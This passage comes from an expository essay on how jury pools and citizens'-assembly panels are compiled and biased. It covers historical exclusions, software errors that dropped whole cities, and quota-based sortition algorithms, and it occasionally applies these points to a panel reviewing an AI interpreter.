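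England had opened its juries to women much earlier, by an Act of December 1919, and the change made it possible to measure the effect of excluding them. The first women sat at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in January 1921. Anwar and colleagues transcribed the handwritten records of two of its courtrooms from 1918 to 1926, a total of 3,335 cases, counting each defendant separately. About 2,150 went before a jury, and the defendant confessed in the rest. The main analysis compares jury verdicts before and after the change, adjusting for the charge and other features of the case.

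After 1921, more than 80 percent of cases had at least one woman on the jury, but women held fewer than a fifth of the seats. The overall conviction rate did not change significantly. The rate for sex offences rose by 16 percentage points, while the rate fell by 10 points for property crimes and 13 for violent crimes. Before the reform, juries had convicted in violent cases at about the same rate whether the victim was a man or a woman. Afterwards, the rate was 20 points higher when the victim was a woman. Convictions also fell among women charged with a mixed group of other offences, at least a third of which concerned abortion, though this result was less reliable.

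English verdicts had to be unanimous, so one woman could block a conviction but not secure one alone. If women on the jury caused the rise in convictions for sex offences, they must have replaced men who would have held out for acquittal, or changed the minds of the men they served with.

In a comparison of this kind, some other change around 1921 could be mistaken for the effect of the reform. Anwar and colleagues found no shift in guilty pleas after allowing for the charges, and no shift in sentence lengths. They also examined juries that stayed on from one trial to the next separately. Lawyers and judges had less opportunity to tailor these juries to later cases, and the number of women on them was unrelated to the victim's sex. In these trials too, more women on the jury raised convictions for violence against women relative to violence against men. The combined evidence is fairly strong,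 although newspaper coverage of the "great experiment" may have influenced male jurors as well.

The property qualification still applied, so the study shows the effect of adding women who met it. Poorer women might have voted differently, but they remained ineligible, as did poorer men.

### The argument for testing competence

Rule-setters defended all of these exclusions partly on the ground of competence, and there is a reasonable argument for requiring it. A defendant's liberty may depend on whether jurors can follow complicated evidence, and it seems odd to require years of training for judges but nothing of jurors. In *De Burca*, Justice Walsh accepted that a legislature may require "certain minimum standards of ability or personal competence".

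Some of the evidence from Ireland supports him. MPs described five jurors who convicted a man of perjury, then went to the judge the next morning and asked to change their verdict, saying they had not understood the case. If the story is accurate, a man lost his freedom because the jurors were confused. But the complaint about Clare turned out, when somebody asked the court, to involve only one man who could not write and one who spoke no English.

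Most of the historical tests did not measure ability. One counted the windows in a man's house, which is little evidence of how well he reasons. Alabama required jurors to read English but exempted men who owned or rented a home, which makes no sense if jurors needed to read. Complaints about jurors continued however strict the tests were. In 1853, a royal commission described English jurors as "unaccustomed to severe intellectual exercise", though all of them were supposed to have met the property test. Hanly finds it hard to know now whether such complaints were true, and suspects that some came from social prejudice.

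In Ireland, complaints about jurors' competence were often complaints about their verdicts. Part of Lord Limerick's evidence against the Clare jurors was that they had not convicted anyone. Bruen regretted that sheriffs could no longer exclude men who were "incompetent or disaffected", but these are different faults, since a farmer who acquits his neighbour out of sympathy may understand the case. A literacy test will reduce the share of such jurors only if people with those sympathies are less likely to be able to read. If they are, a rule-setter can use the test to change verdicts while defending it only as a way to raise standards.

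Henchy called competence "an individual rather than a class attribute". A test based on this principle would use the same questions to examine each candidate on a task the panel has to do, such as following a page of evidence. The examiner would keep the results so that an auditor could compare the people who passed with everyone who took the test.

Even then, control over the questions would affect who passed. The designers of a panel to review an AI interpreter might want to test members' knowledge of the founding text. If the interpreter's operator wrote the questions and model answers, candidates who already read the text as the interpreter does would be more likely to pass.

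### Citizenship, language and criminal record

Many legal systems have dropped property, race and sex as conditions but, like Missouri, still have rules on citizenship, language and criminal record.

Supporters of a citizenship requirement argue that jurors exercise the power of the state and that citizens share a lasting stake in its laws. The requirement is also easy to check where jurors are drawn from the electoral register. But it excludes every foreign resident, including people who have lived in the country for decades and can stand trial in its courts. The Law Reform Commission took up the subject partly because many citizens of other European Union countries had settled in Ireland. English law once allowed a foreigner to have a jury made up half of citizens and half of foreigners, a practice that began with the treatment of Jews in medieval England.

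A citizenship rule for a review panel could become circular. If the founding text defines who belongs to the community, and the AI interpreter has authority over what the text means, then the AI's rulings on membership would determine who could review its rulings. A designer could avoid this by having another body decide who is eligible.

Of the three, a language requirement is the easiest to justify, since a juror who cannot understand the witnesses cannot weigh what they say. The 1871 Irish Act let courts set aside men who spoke no English. The literacy rule of 1876 also excluded men who could follow a trial by ear but could not read. Who fails a language test also depends on which language the court uses. The juror whom the Clare court turned away spoke Irish, as did some of the defendants and witnesses in the west of the country.

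Legislators exclude people with criminal records from juries on the grounds that they have shown disregard for the law and may resent prosecutors. This may be true of some of them, but the rule excludes them all, including someone with a single fraud conviction from thirty years ago. The legal scholar Brian Kalt estimated in 2003 that such rules kept about 30 percent of Black men off juries, compared with more than 6 percent of all American adults. The evidence from Florida suggests that removing Black people from the jury pool can raise the conviction rate of Black defendants.

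Rule-setters can decide whether a ban on jurors with convictions covers all crimes or only serious ones, and whether it lasts for the length of the sentence, for some years afterwards, or for life. A legislature can also change who serves on juries without changing the jury rules. If it turns a minor offence into a felony, everyone later convicted of it loses eligibility, and most of them will come from the places where the police enforce that law hardest.

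## Compiling the list and summoning people

An eligibility law determines who may serve, but someone still has to list the people who qualify and decide which of them to summon, so two places with the same law can end up with very different pools. For centuries officials summoned the people they preferred. Most American courts now use a computer to draw names at random, but it can only draw from the names in its records, and many of the people summoned never reply.

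### Sheriffs and their lists

The County Juries Act 1825 set one property test for most of England, yet counties summoned different sorts of men. Parish officers listed everyone who qualified, and the undersheriff, a salaried county official, chose whom to summon. Hanly found that the undersheriff of Lancashire used only about half of his list because he thought poorly of the rest, especially publicans and beer sellers. A senior clerk at the Old Bailey excused men who lived by manual labour. Both officials described these practices to a parliamentary committee in 1868.

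The Act also required jurors to come from the whole county, but Hertfordshire's juries typically came from three or four parishes. In 1836, Wiltshire magistrates recommended that two parishes about forty miles from Salisbury send their jurors to nearer courts to spare them a long journey. The arrangement had no basis in law but was still in force in the 1890s.

Irish sheriffs had similar freedom. They also chose the grand jury, which decided whether a criminal charge should go to trial and ran much of the county's business. Edward Wakefield, whose account of Ireland appears in the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland's *People, Place and Power*, described gentlemen leaving their cards with the sheriff on the morning the court opened. The sheriff called the names he chose, and the first 23 men to answer took the oath.

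Catholics had been free to serve on grand juries since 1793. According to an account quoted by the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, sheriffs in Tipperary used to call seven Catholic gentlemen, but called none after "the Protestant party" gained the power to nominate the sheriff. Control over the sheriff's appointment thus kept Catholics off the county's grand jury even though the law allowed them to serve.

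The rotation rule of 1871 removed this discretion for trial juries, at least on paper, but a sheriff who broke it could be fined at most £5, which might not have deterred one who wanted a particular verdict. In 1887, according to Hansard, an MP asked whether a judge at Sligo had fined the sheriff for summoning jurors irregularly on a panel that had since been quashed.

Howlin (2009), in *Controlling Jury Composition in Nineteenth-Century Ireland*, argues that many of the authorities' efforts to secure convictions centred on who sat on the jury. Her examples include changes to the property test, the Crown's power to make jurors stand aside, and fines to compel attendance. She regards some of these as legitimate uses of established procedures and others as abuses. Enforcing fines would have changed who sat in counties where wealthy men tended to stay away, even though fines seem neutral.

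### Special juries and Bentham's charge

English law also provided for special juries, whose members were merchants, bankers or men ranked esquire or higher. In the early nineteenth century a court officer picked 48 names, each side struck out 12, and the jury came from the remaining 24. Lawyers also called this a struck jury. The government relied on such juries when it prosecuted its critics for libel.

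The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries*, charged that these juries had become a standing group of dependable men. The book went on sale in 1821, many years after it was printed. Special jurors received a guinea for each case, so a man who wanted the income had reason to please the officer. The right to strike names gave a defendant little protection, because if all 48 men were dependable, he could remove any twelve and still face a dependable jury.

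Bentham was campaigning against the system, so his charge needs checking against lists of the men who served. If an officer draws 48 names at random from a list of 1,000 for each of twenty trials, only about two men should come up five times or more. If thirty men do, the officer is probably choosing them rather than drawing them at random.

The 1825 Act replaced the officer's choice with a draw by lot from a list of special jurors. That made it harder to favour particular men, but the list still contained only the well-off.

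### Key men and coloured tickets

Many American courts filled their lists through the key-man system, in which jury officials asked trusted citizens, such as employers and clergymen, to suggest good jurors. Such a list can be lopsided even if nobody means to exclude anyone, because people tend to recommend those they know. Congress ended the practice in federal courts with the Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968, which required random selection. Some states kept it longer, including Texas, whose version came before the US Supreme Court in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977).

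A random draw can also be biased if the person drawing can see whose name is coming up. In Fulton County, Georgia, officials printed white people's names on white tickets and Black people's names on yellow ones, and a judge drew tickets from a box. None of the roughly sixty people in the pool for the trial of James Avery, a Black man accused of rape, was Black. The judge testified that he had not discriminated. In *Avery v. Georgia* (1953), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction without finding that the judge had discriminated. It reasoned that the colours made discrimination easy and that the state had not explained how a fair draw could have produced an all-white pool.

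### Where people drop out of an automatic system

A 2006 audit of Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, tracked how a group's share of names changed as the court turned its source list into a pool. Black people made up 39.6 percent of the county's adults, but an unadjusted random draw produced a pool with only about half that share. In *Third Judicial Circuit of Michigan Jury System Assessment*, Hannaford-Agor and Munsterman (2006) looked for the cause by following postal areas through each stage, because the court's lists did not record race. The table shows the share of names from areas where more than three-quarters of residents were Black.

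| Stage | Share from mostly Black areas |
|---|---|
| Adult population | 32.6% |
| Source list of licence and state ID holders | 27.9% |
| After the court removed names it considered unavailable | 20.0% |
| People who returned a questionnaire and qualified | 12.3% |

The method works well in Wayne County because its neighbourhoods are so segregated. It would be less reliable where most neighbourhoods are mixed.

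The second drop in the table occurred because the court's software supplier removed everyone on a "suppression file" before each draw. In 2005 this removed 505,635 names, or 37 percent of the source list. The file was meant for people who had died, moved away or served recently, among others, but more than half of its entries were people who had not answered an earlier questionnaire. Until 1997, the court sent these people a second questionnaire, which kept them eligible. It then stopped sending the second questionnaire but continued to remove their names.

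In the mostly Black areas, 54 percent of people did not respond to the questionnaire, compared with 29 percent in the mostly white areas. Each mailing therefore removed a larger share of names from the next one in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones. Hannaford-Agor and Munsterman attribute about 24 percent of the total gap to the source list, 38 percent to the suppression file and 38 percent to the qualification stage, where the main problem was also non-response. The later summons hardly affected the gap.

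People may fail to respond to a summons because it went to an old address, because they distrust the courts, or because they cannot afford to miss work. Victorian juries had less trouble with this. Only about a tenth of the men summoned in Hanly's Gloucestershire sample failed to appear, though these were men of property. In Ireland today, the Bar of Ireland cites reports that up to 70 percent of jurors drop out in some cities.

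Excusals also affect who remains in the pool. A questionnaire reproduced in *United States v. Osorio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 1992) invited lawyers, doctors, dentists, registered nurses, clergy and schoolteachers to ask to be excused, along with anyone whose absence would force a business to close, such as a shopkeeper who worked alone. The form did not list lost wages as a ground, so a warehouse worker who would lose a week's pay may have been tempted to throw it away. Excusals for professionals and non-response by poorer people have opposite effects on the makeup of a pool, so an average may partly hide both.

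### Neighbourhoods and sentences in Houston

Anwar and colleagues measured the consequences of such gaps in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Their records cover about 300,000 people who answered a summons between 2005 and 2012. For each of 129 postal areas, they divided the area's share of the jury pool by its share of the adult population. A ratio of 1 means the area was represented in proportion to its adult population. A quarter of the areas had ratios below 0.61, and another quarter were above 1.39.

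The over-represented areas were mostly suburbs, and their residents were richer and more often white. Under-represented areas tended to supply more than their share of defendants. Questioning and strikes in the courtroom added little to the imbalance, which already existed when the pool arrived. The researchers had no records of the people who stayed away, so they could not tell how much of the imbalance came from the source list and how much from non-response. A 2013 newspaper investigation found that fewer than a third of the people summoned in the county turned up.

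The researchers estimated the effect on trials by comparing pools that differed by chance, as in their Florida studies. They focused on 734 trials in which the defendant could receive a life sentence and the jury would decide both the verdict and the sentence, as Texas allows. Black defendants received longer sentences when more of the pool came from the most over-represented areas. The effects for white and Hispanic defendants were not statistically significant.

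A quarter of the pool came from the most over-represented areas, which held only 12 percent of the county's adults, and another quarter came from the least represented areas, which held 46 percent. The researchers estimated that if every area supplied its proportional share, the median sentence for Black defendants would fall from 31.5 years to 16, counting an acquittal as zero and a life sentence as 99 years. The chance of a life sentence would fall by more than half.

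These figures are probably too high. The researchers call their estimate an upper bound, and they used population counts from the 2000 census, which overstates the imbalance in fast-growing suburbs. The estimate also assumes that extra jurors from an under-represented area would behave like the residents who already respond. The link between the pool and sentences is better supported than the size of the correction because it rests on chance variation between pools. The reason for the link is unclear, but juries from the under-represented areas may have had more Black members, or people of any race who live in mixed neighbourhoods may judge Black defendants differently.

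### A city listed as dead

In 1989, the federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, compiled a new list from the voter rolls of 84 towns. Staff at a Yale University computer centre kept the list and drew names when the court needed them. By the summer of 1992, the court had mailed 4,631 questionnaires but had sent none to Hartford or New Britain, the two largest cities in the area. The two cities had about a sixth of the area's population but 63 percent of its Black adults and 68 percent of its Hispanic adults.

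The omission of Hartford was discovered because a defendant, Luis Colon Osorio, challenged the grand jury that had indicted him. The court first rejected his motion as late, then allowed a constitutional challenge to proceed. After both sides were allowed to examine the questionnaires, a count by town showed that none had gone to Hartford. The manager of the computer list testified that this was due to chance. The list held about 5,500 Hartford names out of roughly 68,000, so a random draw would have sent Hartford around 375 questionnaires. A statistician put the odds of sending none at less than one in 10 to the 174th power.

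The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the indictment in August 1992, before anyone knew the cause. The government had argued that Osorio's grand jury pool was representative, but the judge held that the selection process had to be fair regardless of how one draw turned out. A month later, The New York Times' *Court Computer Says All Hartford Is Dead* (1992) reported that court workers had found the fault. Somebody had entered the city's name in the wrong position in the records, so the "d" at the end of "Hartford" landed in a space where it meant "deceased". The exclusion had lasted about three years. Nobody has explained why New Britain's names, which reached the computer centre on paper, were never typed in.

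The court's staff corrected the list but kept using names they had already drawn from the old one, so defective pools continued for more than a year after the ruling against them. For the trial of Gary Jackman in September 1993, the jury clerk took 78 names that came from the old list and only 22 from the corrected one. The pool that reported had no Black members and one Hispanic member. In *United States v. Jackman* (1995), the Second Circuit overturned his bank robbery conviction.

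### The missing names in Kent County

Kent County, Michigan, changed its jury software in April 2001 to save on fees. The county's own technicians wrote the replacement, and a wrong setting made it draw from only 118,169 of the 456,435 names on the source list. Those names came disproportionately from areas with few Black residents.

A software problem reduced the number of Black residents summoned for jury service by a Michigan court from June 2001 to August 2002, according to findings set out in the Michigan Supreme Court's *People v. Bryant* (2012). In January 2002, a defendant named Bryant objected that his pool of 45 appeared to contain only one Black person. The jury clerk correctly explained that the program took no account of race, and the judge concluded that Black residents were choosing not to take part. An expert estimated that in the first three months of 2002 the court sent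 163 summonses to Black residents, instead of the 322 expected from an unbiased draw. The problem made a pool with at most one Black member about four times as likely.

The *Grand Rapids Press* made the error public in 2002. By then juries had convicted defendants who had not objected because they did not know anything was wrong. One of them, Garcia-Dorantes, lost in the state courts for failing to object, but he won a federal challenge, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that result in *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015). Bryant had objected in time, but the Michigan Supreme Court reinstated his conviction, holding that the shortfall in pools over those three months was not large enough to be unfair.

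When people complained in Hartford and Kent County, officials could plausibly blame chance or low turnout. Both do produce unbalanced pools, so a designer needs records to distinguish them from a fault. Comparing each area's share of the letters sent with its share of the population would have exposed the Hartford error after the first mailing. The Kent County error was subtler, but checking the number of names loaded would have caught it, since the program was missing nearly three-quarters of them.

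### Choices for a designer

The usual advice is to merge several **source lists**. Anwar and colleagues note that some states add tax, unemployment or welfare records to the voter and licence lists, and Connecticut's federal court added driver records after the Hartford failure. A person who appears twice on the merged list will have twice the chance of selection unless the duplicates are removed. The Wayne County figures suggest that a better list has a limited effect, since about three-quarters of the gap arose at later stages.

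**Updating addresses** did not reduce the rate of undeliverable mail when Wayne County tried it for one draw. Hannaford-Agor and Munsterman suspect that the court cancelled out the benefit by running its suppression file again afterwards. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether updating works elsewhere.

Jurors who respond only after a follow-up may differ from those who answer the first letter, for example by trusting the courts less. If so, a second letter could change verdicts more than the Houston estimates imply. Hannaford-Agor and Munsterman recommended that Wayne County resume its follow-up programme and monitor the results. They also advised it to stop removing non-responders from the list. This change costs almost nothing and doesn't require guessing why people failed to reply.

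A court can also **send extra letters** to areas that supply too few jurors. Anwar and colleagues favour this because it works whatever the cause of the shortage. Wayne County added 110,000 Detroit names to its list, and the share of qualified jurors from mostly Black areas rose from 12.3 to 24.8 percent. The overall non-response rate also rose, from 37.7 to 45.7 percent, and the new non-responders went onto the suppression file. Whoever sets the number of extra letters can also favour any area they like. A formula tied to census figures and published before the draw would make that harder.

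The case for better **pay** is more indirect. Anwar and colleagues list lost income and job security among the reasons people stay away, so pay that covers a day's wages should make it easier for poorer people to serve. Its effect on the pool depends on how many non-responders stay away for financial reasons and how many never received the letter. Bentham's guinea men suggest that a fee is safer if jurors cannot earn it repeatedly by pleasing the person who selects them.

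A designer can require the court to keep a copy of the list and the starting number the selection software used for each random draw, so that an outsider can repeat the draw with a separate program and compare the names. This would be particularly useful for a panel reviewing an AI interpreter, because the interpreter's operator might also offer to supply the selection software.

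## Drawing a panel from volunteers by quota

Citizens' assemblies, unlike courts, cannot order people to attend. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5 percent of people contacted are willing to take part. These volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population, so organisers set quotas and use software to pick a panel that meets them. The quotas correct much of this imbalance, but they also give the organiser more rules to write.

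### From invitation to panel

The organiser first sends letters to a random sample of residents. At the usual response rates, recruiting a pool of 300 volunteers takes 6,000 to 15,000 letters. Each volunteer fills in a form about traits such as age, sex and education, and software then draws a panel from the pool. Flanigan and Volić report in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) that Panelot, a free website for this last step, drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

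A simple lottery among the volunteers would tend to produce a panel with the same imbalances as the volunteer pool. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, give the example of a climate assembly with 100 seats and 1,000 volunteers. In the population, 18 percent of people are "not very concerned" about climate change, but only 50 of the volunteers (5 percent) are. A simple lottery would seat about five of them. If a quota requires at least 16, these 50 volunteers must have an average chance of selection of at least 32 percent, while the other 950 share at most 84 seats and have an average chance of under 9 percent.

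These unequal chances partly offset differences in how often people accept invitations. Suppose 5 percent of graduates accept, but only 2 percent of other people do. A volunteer without a degree then needs 2.5 times a graduate's chance in the final draw for both to have had the same chance when invited. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues proposed estimating from survey data how likely each volunteer was to accept, and weighting the draw accordingly. Most later methods have the simpler aim of making chances within the pool as equal as the quotas allow.

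Neither approach corrects for traits that nobody recorded. The non-graduates who volunteer may be more confident, or angrier about the topic, than those who ignore the letter. The Florida study of lawyers' strikes suggests that such differences within a demographic group can affect decisions.

### A pool of ten

A small example shows how quotas affect each volunteer's chance of being selected. An organiser wants a panel of four from a population in which half the people are women and half are graduates. Ten people volunteer. Seven have degrees (four women and three men), and three do not (one woman and two men). The quotas require two women and two men, and two graduates and two non-graduates.

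Ten people can form 210 panels of four, but only 30 of those meet both quotas. In 24 of the 30, each of the four types has one seat. In the other six, two women with degrees sit with both of the men without degrees. The organiser picks one of the 30 at random.

Now the organiser adds a third quota, requiring at least one member under 30. Only two volunteers are under 30, a woman and a man who both have degrees. Fifteen of the 30 panels include at least one of them. The table shows each person's chance of serving.

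| Volunteers | Two quotas | Three quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Woman without a degree (1) | 80% | 80% |
| Men without a degree (2) | 60% | 60% |
| Woman graduate under 30 (1) | 30% | 60% |
| Other women graduates (3) | 30% | 20% |
| Man graduate under 30 (1) | 27% | 53% |
| Other men graduates (2) | 27% | 13% |

The older men with degrees become half as likely to be selected, although the quotas for sex and education have not changed. The chance that the panel includes at least one of the two younger volunteers rises from 50 to 100 percent. If those two were also the only volunteers who favoured a strict reading of a founding text, the age quota would guarantee a seat to someone with that view, although the published rule would mention only age.

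### Greedy selection and Leximin

Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so organisers need an algorithm. Early programs used greedy algorithms, which built the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. These programs were useful because finding any valid panel can be a hard computing problem, but their designers did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

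Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested a greedy program, Legacy, on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of serving. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent, but the least favoured volunteer's chance was at most 0.03 percent. The volunteers with the lowest chances had many traits that were over-represented in the pool. Much the same groups are over-represented each time invitation letters go out, so Legacy probably shut these people out of assemblies almost completely.

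The researchers' replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest volunteer's chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no other panel helps. In the largest pool, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 percent. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under Leximin ranged from 26 to 65 percent of the average.

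Leximin outputs a fairly short list of panels with a probability for each, which an organiser can turn into a public lottery. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the list into 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, with some panels appearing more than once. Lottery machines then drew three digits. Before the draw, volunteers could check their own chances and everyone else's by counting how many of the 1,000 panels included each person.

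### When volunteers lie

Organisers usually rely on what volunteers write on the form, and quotas give some volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a climate panel of ten with two seats for people who are less concerned about the issue. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers truthfully has an 8 in 96 chance of being chosen, about 8 percent. If she claims to be less concerned, she becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 percent. If she is chosen, she also takes a seat from the group the quota was meant to protect.

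No algorithm can remove this incentive entirely, because any method that meets the quotas must favour people from scarce groups. But Leximin can make it much stronger. Suppose half of each panel must be city residents and half must be graduates, and most volunteers are city residents without degrees. Each of them who serves must be matched by a rural graduate on the same panel, so if the pool has no rural graduates, none of them can serve. If one of them falsely claimed to be a rural graduate, one of the others could serve on each panel. Leximin would then put the liar on every panel, because it raises the lowest chances of selection first.

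The opposite rule, Minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. It limits the gain from lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks. In its main version, the algorithm looks for the lottery with the smallest value of

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

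The first term grows when somebody's chance is far above average, and the second when somebody's is far below. In the pool of ten with two quotas, the only real choice is how often to use panels with one seat for each type. Using them more often helps the men with degrees, who have the lowest chance, but it also raises the already high chance of the only woman without one. The methods settle this as follows:

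| Method | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 29% | 86% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 27% | 80% |
| Goldilocks | 23% | 69% |
| Minimax | 22% | 67% |

The differences can be larger in practice. Baharav and Flanigan tested the methods on nine real pools. In one, the highest chance of selection under Leximin was 3.5 times the lowest achievable maximum, compared with 1.4 times under Goldilocks. In seven of the nine, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of the best possible values for both the highest and lowest chances. In four pools, the quotas forced at least one volunteer onto every panel, whichever algorithm was used. An organiser can reduce this problem by inviting more people, so that more volunteers compete for each hard-to-fill seat, or by dropping a quota.

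The theory assumes that liars know the whole pool and may work together. Organisers report anecdotally that liars mostly act alone and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, especially where the claim is hard to check.

### Drawing from every valid panel

Leximin and Goldilocks control each person's chance of selection, but different lotteries can produce the same individual chances. Suppose a panel of two is drawn from four volunteers, A, B, C and D. A lottery between the pairs AB and CD gives everyone a 50 percent chance, and so does a lottery over all six possible pairs. In the first, A and B serve either together or not at all. A rule-setter who knew that A tended to defer to B could favour the first lottery and still publish equal chances.

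de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, avoid this choice by making every valid panel equally likely, as in the pool of ten. They call this maximum entropy, since it is the most random lottery that the quotas allow. The method is easy to explain. The organiser draws a panel at random from the whole pool, checks it against the quotas, and starts again if it fails. In practice that would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the valid panels in a cleverer way and gets the same result. It worked on 78 of 86 real pools. All eight failures had at least eight categories of quota.

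The researchers then removed one category of quota at a time and checked how often the panels still met the removed quotas by chance. Maximum-entropy panels met them more often than Leximin panels. Leximin uses so few panels that often none of them met the removed quota. This matters because organisers can never set quotas on every relevant trait.

The drawback of maximum entropy is that some volunteers have a very low chance of selection. On the 47 pools that all the methods could handle, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 percent, compared with 8 percent under Leximin. A second version of the algorithm aims to match Leximin's individual chances while spreading the lottery over as many panels as possible, but it is slower and handled only 48 of the 86 pools.

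With maximum entropy, the quotas for a panel reviewing an AI interpreter completely determine the lottery, so whoever runs the software has no further choice to make. That advantage is worth some loss of equality if people distrust the organiser and the quotas themselves are sound.

### What the organiser still decides

Research on manipulation in these lotteries mostly concerns volunteers who misreport their traits, and takes the quotas as given. The safeguards it proposes against a dishonest organiser are public lotteries, which let people confirm that nobody is "stacking the panel", and a requirement that organisers justify their quotas. But a public lottery only shows that the final draw was fair. An organiser could try several sets of quotas in private, compare the resulting lists of panels, and hold a fair public draw from the list they liked best.

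One remedy is to publish the quotas before anyone sees the pool, but sometimes no panel can meet them all. This happened in one of the ten assemblies that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied. Its organisers had ranked the quotas by importance, so the researchers could relax the least important one. Publishing such a ranking in advance would let an organiser adjust the quotas without choosing which group loses out.

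The choice of traits matters most, as the pool of ten shows. Quotas on separate traits also leave combinations unprotected, so a panel can have enough women and enough young people but no young women. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, because six traits with three values each give 729 combinations, far more than the seats on any ordinary panel. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, instead measure how similar people are across all their traits and require every large enough cluster of similar people to have members on the panel. Their method still requires someone to decide which traits count towards similarity.

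Quotas can also leave out small groups. A group with 10 percent of the population has a proportional share of 0.4 seats on a panel of four, which rounds to zero every time, even though its share over five panels adds up to two seats. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how permanent assemblies could represent such groups over a series of panels. A standing review panel would need a rule for doing this if a religious or linguistic minority read the founding text differently from everyone else.

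A quota can fail if its band, the range of numbers it accepts, is too wide. In the pool of ten, suppose the organiser accepts one or two non-graduates instead of exactly two. The number of valid panels rises from 30 to 78, and 48 of them have only one non-graduate. If all 78 are equally likely, the panel will have too few non-graduates 62 percent of the time, and the chance that the woman without a degree is selected falls from 80 to 46 percent. An organiser who likes the imbalance among the volunteers can therefore use a wide band to keep much of it while still claiming to use quotas.

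Organisers also decide whom to invite. Germany keeps its population registers locally, so an organiser has to choose municipalities before people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes organisers dividing the task into 42 draws, one for each combination of federal state and municipality size. French assemblies have recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The wording of the invitation probably matters too, since a letter that names a divisive topic will attract people who already care about it.

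These rules help only if recruiters follow them. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections. According to Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it had been biased.

### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Quotas often exist to protect some of these groups, so a panel that was balanced when drawn may not be balanced when it meets.

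Some organisers choose a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add seats for groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, then choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. On real data, this restored the balance better than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates.

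However, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that the method uses no lottery. If one set of alternates is best, the algorithm always picks it, so some volunteers are certain to be chosen. Anyone who can adjust the estimated dropout risks can therefore influence who becomes an alternate. They instead choose a panel that can withstand dropouts, while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection between upper and lower limits.

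An organiser who handpicks replacements after learning who has dropped out has the same power as a clerk who packs a jury. Drawing the alternates by lot along with the panel, and deciding in advance how they will be called up, would remove most of that power.

### Quotas on attitudes

Some organisers set quotas on opinions as well as demographic traits. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

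The case for attitude quotas is that opinions often affect both who volunteers and how they decide. A climate assembly balanced by age, sex and education could still consist almost entirely of people worried about the climate. In Sweden, lay judges' political party affected verdicts in some kinds of case, which also suggests that demographic balance is not enough. If opinions about a founding text affect who volunteers to review its interpreter, a panel without an attitude quota could lean heavily one way before it hears a case.

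The main argument against attitude quotas is that nobody can check an opinion. Volunteers can improve their chance of selection by lying about their views, as in the climate example, and the gain grows with the imbalance among volunteers. Party registration is harder to fake where the state records it, but a determined volunteer could change it in advance.

Organisers also need to know how common each opinion is. A census does not record this, so they have to rely on a survey, and small changes in its wording can change the result. If the interpreter's operator wrote the questions, it could word them so that more people appeared to agree with the interpreter, which would give that side more seats. The procedure is also awkward because one reason to hold an assembly is that polls pick up opinions people have hardly thought about, yet an attitude quota allocates seats according to such a poll.

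An attitude quota therefore seems justified only if the opinion clearly affects who volunteers and a body independent of the organiser measures how common it is in the population. If either condition is in doubt, the organiser can ask volunteers for their opinions, set no quota on the answers, and publish how the panel compares with the population. The comparison would show whether the panel was lopsided, and lying would not improve a volunteer's chance of a seat.

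## Questioning candidates and removing them for cause

Organisers of citizens' assemblies sometimes ask volunteers for their opinions so that they can balance the panel. Courts question candidates during voir dire to remove those who cannot judge the case fairly, and a judge may remove any number of them. Removing candidates related to the defendant has little effect on the pool because there are few of them, but removing candidates for an opinion that much of the public holds can change it greatly, as in American death penalty trials.

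### How a judge finds bias

The judge or the lawyers ask candidates about their ties to the parties, what they know of the case, and any views that might affect their verdict. A candidate with opinions about the case may still serve if she can put them aside and decide on the evidence. The side that wants her removed has to show through questioning that she cannot, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), and the judge decides whether to believe her.

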